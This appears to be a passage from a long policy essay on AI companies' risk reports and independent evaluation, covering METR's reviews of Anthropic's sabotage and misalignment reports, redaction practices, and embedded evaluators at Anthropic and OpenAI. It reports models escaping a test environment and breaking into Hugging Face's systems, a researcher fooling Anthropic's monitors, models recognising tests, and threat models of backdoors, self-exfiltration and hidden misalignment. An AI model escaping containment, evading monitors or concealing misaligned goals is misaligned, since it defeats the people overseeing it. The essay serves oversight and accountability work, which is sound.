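Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report, and METR reviewed it from outside the company.

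For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, so METR could see what the redactions hid from the public. METR also asked Anthropic for specific assurances about the models the report covered, then followed up in writing and in interviews with staff. These assurances mattered because Anthropic wanted its conclusion to extend to future models similar to the current ones, and the public cannot judge how similar they are.

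One of METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. Nobody could have found these miscommunications by reading the report, because the people who wrote it didn't know about them. This is a good reason to let reviewers question staff, even at a company that means to be honest.

### Opus 4.6 and the limits of counting redactions

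METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is much more detailed. Anthropic had listed eight ways Opus 4.6 might sabotage something important, such as planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, copying itself out of the company, or distorting decisions inside a major government. METR graded the evidence and reasoning for each. It agreed with Anthropic on five and mostly agreed on the other three.

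Anthropic also made four general claims that weighed against every kind of sabotage. METR accepted three. It was uncertain about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Much of the other evidence depends on that claim.

METR had several reasons for doubt. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including honeypots (staged chances to misbehave), without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic's alignment assessment also missed some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6, so there might have been other misbehaviour that nobody had caught. Finally, Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals, so it is hard to name a test result that would have proved Anthropic wrong.

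The evidence about the model's abilities was also thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not do much on its own, and METR did not think the survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability. Anthropic made few predictions about which long tasks the model would fail, and it did not use methods such as fine-tuning to test how well the model could learn to disguise its reasoning.

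METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. There is no such reassurance for a withheld model, because the public would not see any incidents.

The public version of the report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR had minor objections to two of the labels. It said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. But METR concluded that the public would have learned little about the risk from the redacted passages, and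 that they had little influence on its verdict.

That makes the public version look nearly complete, but the number of redactions is a poor measure of what readers missed. Anthropic also told METR things in private correspondence that were never in the report, so there was nothing to redact. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included them. Some of them changed METR's mind on particular points:

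- In SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained mistakes.
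- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks to see whether they rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and that a basic check by people suggested these were no worse than the rest. With other details of the scan, this led METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor.
- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. After learning privately how the scale and training had changed, and running its own tests, METR thought the differences might be too large for that.

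Not all of the new information favoured Anthropic, which suggests that the company was answering questions rather than arguing its case. But public readers of the original report saw a SHADE-Arena result that Anthropic thought was probably too high, with no visible redaction to indicate that anything was missing.

METR published reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, the one it received on 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. It recommends its review of the February version, because that one covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is sensible, because if readers had only the later review, they would not see which weaknesses Anthropic fixed after METR pointed them out.

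### A conclusion that the evidence did not support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

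Anthropic had again relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys can be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The error was minor, but each answer matters in a small survey, and an outsider who saw only Anthropic's summary could not have spotted it.

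METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research. AI could speed up research a great deal while people still do part of the work, and a large enough speed-up could be dangerous in similar ways. Even perfect evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace researchers would not have ruled this out.

METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. The tests are better evidence than the absence of reports, because a company that had automated its own research might not announce it.

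METR could reject the argument but accept the conclusion because it had tested the model separately. A reviewer with only the report could have concluded only that the claim was unsupported. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, which is more than most companies visibly do with outside criticism, and wrote a second review of the anticipated changes.

### The August 2026 report

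Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report considers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's most capable model on that date was Model 2, which it used only internally. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, Anthropic's next most capable model, but worse in some areas. Customers couldn't test Model 2, so outsiders depended on the report and its reviewers for almost everything they knew about it.

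Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It based the rating on eight claims. It argued mainly by dividing misalignment into three kinds and assessing how concerning each is and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | How much there is to worry about | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
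|---|---|---|
| Known to Anthropic | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but appearing only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The remaining claims support this core. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills needed to do harm unnoticed. It also argues that it has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

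Pervasive misalignment is the most dangerous kind, and Anthropic has the least confidence that its safeguards would contain it. So a lot depends on the claim that it is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to produce misalignment make it somewhat unlikely.
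- The training that these particular models went through was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- The alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

None of the four lines of evidence alone supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely". Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining them, which is reasonable if they could fail independently, but they probably can't, at least not entirely. Anthropic learned how earlier models behaved partly through similar alignment assessments, so a kind of misalignment that these assessments miss would undermine both the first line of evidence and the last. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

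Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that talk of "auditing" them is therefore premature. The August report is more structured than that suggests, with numbered claims and a stated role for each. But she is right that most of them would be hard to prove wrong. For example, Anthropic could find a serious case of hidden misalignment next month and still maintain that "very unlikely" had been a fair description.

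The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors in a long argument, but Anthropic trained both Claude and the models under review, so a favorable review from it is no substitute for one from an outsider.

### What METR concluded in October

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess the misalignment argument. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have employee-like access because METR took on the work before Anthropic announced arrangements for such access on 15 October.

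Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none of them to the review's conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, because the review was not flattering. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, readers might not have known it existed.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic had the risk level right. But METR attributed that level mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

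By October, METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most important finding in the series for anyone who relies on published safety reports. In March, METR had judged that the redacted passages made little difference.

Redacting a risk report purely on security grounds tends to make the safeguards look better than they are, even if every redaction is justified and Anthropic does not intend to mislead anyone. Details of what a monitor missed could help an attacker, while a description of a monitor working as intended is usually safer to publish. The public version therefore tends to leave out more of the failures than the successes.

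Anthropic could correct for this without publishing the examples, and with very little benefit to an attacker. In the public version, it could disclose that the missing passages describe monitoring failures, and say roughly how many there are and whether they would lower a reader's confidence.

### What a reader of the public version would have thought

Someone with only the public report would probably have reached the same overall rating as METR. They would not have thought the monitoring was perfect, because the report's long appendix on monitoring includes a section on limitations, and the report discloses some embarrassing incidents elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses several of these incidents, including one in which agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources with nobody monitoring them. Readers who remembered METR's spring report on four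 companies would also have known that a METR researcher had fooled Anthropic's monitors.

But the public reader would have overestimated how much the monitoring was keeping the risk low, and would have been wrong about how long the risk was likely to stay low. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment. A catastrophe would also require the safeguards to fail and the model to be capable enough to cause one. The table multiplies these three chances. The left-hand column of results uses the public reader's view of the safeguards, and the right-hand column uses METR's view after seeing the withheld examples.

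| Chance that the model is capable enough | Risk if safeguards fail 40% of the time | Risk if safeguards fail 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

While the model's abilities are limited, the public reader's risk estimate differs from METR's by only 0.04 percentage points, and both might call the risk low. With a more capable model, the same disagreement about safeguards makes their estimates differ by 0.4 points. The public reader's mistake therefore matters little in July but much more later, and Anthropic's models were improving quickly.

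The reason the risk is low also affects what people would ask Anthropic to do. Somebody who believes that monitoring keeps the risk low will be fairly relaxed about the next model as long as the monitoring stays in place. If the main protection is the model's limited ability, Anthropic needs a new safety argument for each stronger model, and better monitoring before it trains one.

METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher level of risk. This is a serious limitation, because a reassuring verdict was likely whether or not the risk was low. Much of the problem came from METR's reliance on a single document written by Anthropic, in which it would have had little chance of noticing an omission.

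Nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic tried to manipulate it. The internal report contained examples that made Anthropic look worse, which a company that only wanted a good verdict would not supply. But the method would work badly on such a company, which could write an "internal" report for the reviewer, leave out the worst incidents, and truthfully tell the public that the reviewer had seen the unredacted text.

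### More access and more redaction in November

METR's next review drew on far more evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

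*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR did get benchmark scores for those models and the dates on which most employees could start using them. Outsiders normally have only public launch dates, which don't exist for models that are never launched and can come after employees have already started using a model.

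METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare, and they have less time if a company recognises months late that it has been crossed.

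The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

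The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered most. Someone reading only the public version would have concluded that the factor was below two, whereas the private version would have led them to conclude that nobody at Anthropic was sure. This difference came from the choice of words, not from redaction for security.

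METR's own estimate was for October and measured something slightly different, the overall pace at which Anthropic's models were improving. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

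METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.8 times. Both numbers are so uncertain that the true figure could easily be above or below two. The evidence therefore supports calling a twofold speed-up from AI alone plausible, but not much more than that.

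Most readers will have to trust METR on more than the arithmetic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is commercial, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would also consider it a safety reason.

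Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was missing. This was an important improvement on the October terms. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

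Anthropic redacted much of METR's November assessment but nothing in its October review, even though the October contract let Anthropic block publication entirely and the November contract gave METR more protection. This is probably because the November assessment contained more private evidence. The October reviewers had read one document and mostly gave their opinion of its argument. In November, METR had weeks of internal data to report, much of which would interest a competitor. As evaluators get deeper access, they will probably learn more but be able to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

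Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this as the purpose of the arrangement. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions. This works best when the evidence clearly supports one conclusion. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another competent team might have interpreted the same material differently. Anthropic could check this by showing the material to a second evaluator, who would write down a verdict before seeing METR's, and letting both publish. This would not require revealing anything more to competitors.

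## Evaluators working inside the companies

For most of its work on Anthropic's risk reports, METR relied on documents written by Anthropic and answers from Anthropic's staff. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's, so they can read the logs, try the systems and question the engineers directly. This makes them much more likely to notice if the company's account leaves out something important.

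### The first two engagements

METR was the first to place an evaluator inside a company, at Anthropic in March 2026. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research institute GovAI, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider sending prompts through an interface would probably never have found it. Anthropic fixed another in less than 24 hours. METR included the results in its spring report on four companies.

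This was a fair test of the monitoring, because the monitoring could fail and did. But the test covered only some of the monitors, and METR does not say in its account whether staff respond properly to alerts.

The second engagement followed an accident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust, went to OpenAI to investigate what the models had done. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, partly because they had to ask how OpenAI had put together the data and request a fuller set of transcripts.

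The investigators worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 in API credits. The transcripts were missing an estimated 10% of the original agents' activity. The investigators also couldn't inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly or query the model involved. Without the model, they couldn't replay the episode with one thing changed, so it was easier to establish what the original agents did than why they did it.

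OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. The public report does describe the limits on the investigators' access and how much the redactions mattered, so readers can at least judge how far to rely on it.

### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded evaluation was an experiment until the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to commit to it publicly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to the practice. He offered an outside team desks, company laptops, ongoing access, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material, as well as material confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

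On 12 September, Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, and an open letter from evaluators also links to a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. General support doesn't specify what evaluators could see or publish, so outsiders can compare only Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges with later terms.

### Anthropic's arrangements

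On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. However, a company without a veto can still remove evidence, as Anthropic did when it heavily redacted METR's November assessment.

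Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's announcement says evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

The Accenture partnership is hard to reconcile with the last of these. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would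 be better. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the people running a billion-dollar line of business would presumably like it to continue, and they may be the ones who decide how to word an awkward finding.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

### OpenAI's pilots

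OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The evaluators' terms differ a good deal.

Apollo Research has the largest announced team, with six people who will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the people and systems that control them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions.

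The terms are stricter about what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example by finding a gap in the test records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes conversations much less useful for learning about things that left no record.

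Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, narrower project. For six weeks from early December, Transluce examines whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models and read their raw chain of thought. They can also see some of the internal tests, many past transcripts and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, much as the repositories that handle requests for clinical trial data publish records of refusals.

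At least one of the models Transluce will test is used only inside OpenAI, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public will see results only for models already released. This is the most damaging restriction in the published terms for anyone trying to check claims about withheld models, because even an outsider who has run a proper test on the right model can't publish the result.

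METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again.

Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug and align training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it seems the least like an independent check.

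The table compares the engagements for which the number of staff or the length is public.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system for monitoring agents | Findings in METR's report on four companies |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Six days on site | Transcripts and message board entries, but not the model | Public report with redactions |
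| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Employee-like | Risk assessments that Anthropic cannot veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | Two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Public report on released models only |

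### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. This will probably put off employees who want to raise a concern quietly.

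OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The evaluators will see checkpoints and training records that outsiders have rarely seen, but they will still have far less freedom than an employee.

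Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord it signed later in September, and did not mention Altman's.

Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the terms within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Nightingale's researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

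Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the agreement. They know about it only because Apollo is free to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential to the pilot. Under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, Apollo might have had to either work with too little access and say nothing about it, or leave without explaining why.

### Seven design questions

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle. It focuses on companies' internal use of AI because outside testing has been weakest there.

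| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents, limits on what agents can reach, alignment, and wider matters such as the security of weights | At least monitoring, limits on agents and alignment |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all of them, with the access of an employee doing similar work |
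| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
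| Where do they take serious concerns? | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board |

Under the paper's standard, evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior alignment researchers or the staff who do similar risk assessments. The company should grant requests for relevant information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. Evaluators may not see everything, since most employees don't either, but when the company refuses a request, they can ask whether its own risk team has that information.

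Evaluators need several sources because each can mislead them in a different way. A policy document may describe a procedure that nobody follows. Staff may speak less freely when an evaluator is present. A test of the live system shows how it works today, but not how the company handled an incident last month. Where the sources conflict, the evaluator knows what to investigate further.

The case for continuous work is that companies change their models, tools and monitors all the time. If evaluators visited briefly once a quarter, a fault that appeared at a random moment would wait more than six weeks, on average, for the next visit. A company that could choose when to invite them might pick times when it expected a good result. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to adopt the staff's point of view, so the paper suggests that colleagues who are not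 embedded should periodically review the findings. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, it recommends repeated visits as a stopgap.

The paper would give companies a narrow right to redact sensitive information from publication, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the missing material matters. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepts, how it will carry them out, and why it rejects the rest. This response would help outsiders tell whether a company acted on a finding, which the Belfer Center documented they can seldom do.

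The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a company stop publication of the findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement. More companies might take part on those terms, and readers would at least know that a report was missing. In METR's spring project on four companies, by contrast, a company could have withdrawn silently.

The paper recommends escalating to a government body only in particularly serious cases, and only when the company's own oversight has failed. It acknowledges that this will be difficult to arrange while companies take part voluntarily, since a company that fears being reported to the government can decline to host evaluators.

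### Why evaluators want to see training

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A warning sign may also appear midway through training and disappear by the end, either because the problem has gone or because the model has stopped writing it down. The GovAI paper cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which remarks showing that the model thought it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An evaluator who saw only the last checkpoint could not have measured that rise.

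Evaluators can also use training records to answer questions that no test of the model could answer. For its spring report, METR had to take the companies' word that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic has since disclosed that a technical error made part of the reward depend on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. An evaluator with access to the training configuration could look for such an error without waiting for the company to find it.

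Evaluators should be able to run their own tests as well as review the company's. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model known as Hacker-Opus, which was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who checked only whether Anthropic ran those tests correctly would also have missed the misalignment.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

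More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control. The company does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and never makes payment depend on what they find.
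- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and they can say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Redaction is time-limited and protects only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
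- Evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter and the GovAI paper agree on editorial control, narrow redaction and access like an employee's. This agreement counts for less as evidence because two of the paper's authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the letter, and several signatories run organisations that could be hired as embedded evaluators. The main differences are practical. GovAI adds a timetable for reports and a duty on companies to respond, while the forum places more emphasis on having several evaluators and protecting their funding.

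OpenAI's agreement with Transluce meets some of the forum's conditions. Transluce has editorial control, takes no payment, can disclose its terms, and can raise concerns directly with the board committee. But OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information, a much wider category than the forum allows, and Transluce says its access falls short of an employee's. As for Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, the forum does not rule out payment as such. But Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it would need to show that it has no other significant business with Anthropic.

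### Apollo's claim-by-claim method

An evaluator with a desk and a laptop still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify particular safety claims. For scheming, which Apollo defines here as a model's covert attempts to subvert its developers, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a company should be able to make before it continues developing frontier AI. Each would need different evidence:

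- Training did not reward subversion. Evaluators could sample training tasks and check whether a model could score well by undermining its controls. One such task would count against the claim.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion. A single clear case would be damaging, but a clean result is weak evidence if the model recognises the tests.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal use. One confirmed attempt would refute this, provided the company's logs recorded it.
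- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Evaluators could plant examples and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught all 60 planted examples, they might still miss up to about 5% of similar ones.

These are better claims to test than "very unlikely" because an evaluator can say beforehand what would count as failure for each one. A good result on the last claim also makes the one about internal use more believable, since a clean log is weak evidence if the monitors are poor.

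OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo assess versions of all four claims, but one is weaker than the original. The claim in Apollo's October proposal was that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas the claim in the pilot is only that it is "detectable". A company might meet the weaker standard but not the original if its monitors could detect such reasoning but it did not run them on all of its agents. If OpenAI limits the assessment to one part of one model's training, Apollo could address little more than the claim about rewards, and only for that model.

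### Objections from critics

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, because the two have social ties, METR is small, and Anthropic can revoke its access. Such ties are hard to avoid, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know each other. The GovAI paper considers a ban on evaluators with past connections to AI companies impractical. It proposes instead that evaluators disclose such connections, rotate between reviews where there are enough evaluators, and wait before joining a company they have assessed or one of its rivals.

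METR's October review of Anthropic's evidence was far from flattering, which partly answers Gyges's objection. But METR also left some unflattering claims out of its spring report, and outsiders can't tell whether a less friendly evaluator would have kept them in. Hosting a second organisation with no such ties would answer the objection better than any assurance from METR.

The small size of these evaluations is easier to fix. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, more than thirty times what METR put into its pilot at Anthropic. But a company's agents can produce more transcripts in a few days than a team could read in a year, so embedded evaluators will have to rely on AI to read them, as METR and Redwood did, and the tools may come from the company they are checking. Embedding evaluators also takes scarce staff away from testing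 models before release.

Gyges's most serious objection is that companies can revoke evaluators' access, and nobody has fully answered it. An agreement can guarantee access for a set period, but a company that volunteered can refuse to renew it. The main deterrent is embarrassment, which works only if the evaluator can tell the public what happened. An evaluator's right to describe the terms of its access therefore matters more than it might seem.

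Brookings, the Washington think tank, has raised a different objection, that access is not evidence. A company can truthfully say that independent experts are working inside it long before they have found anything, and the public may find their presence reassuring. But evaluators cannot get the evidence without access, and Apollo and Transluce have both committed to publishing reports. Until those reports appear, OpenAI's pilots give the public reason to expect evidence about its models, but they do not yet support the claim that the models are safe.

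Ajeya Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence before anyone discusses auditing it. Anyone could then criticise it, and readers would not have to trust the few people the company let in. Anthropic's worry about helping malicious actors or competitors is justified for details about training and security, but much less so for the number of serious incidents or the share of agent activity that the company monitors. Companies could publish those figures now and have embedded evaluators check them. The forum's letter similarly argues that embedded evaluations should add to public transparency, not replace it.

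Cotra also complains that companies make no structured claims for an auditor to test. Apollo's method partly addresses this by providing such claims for one kind of risk, but a company still has to adopt them without weakening them.

### Comparison with bank examiners

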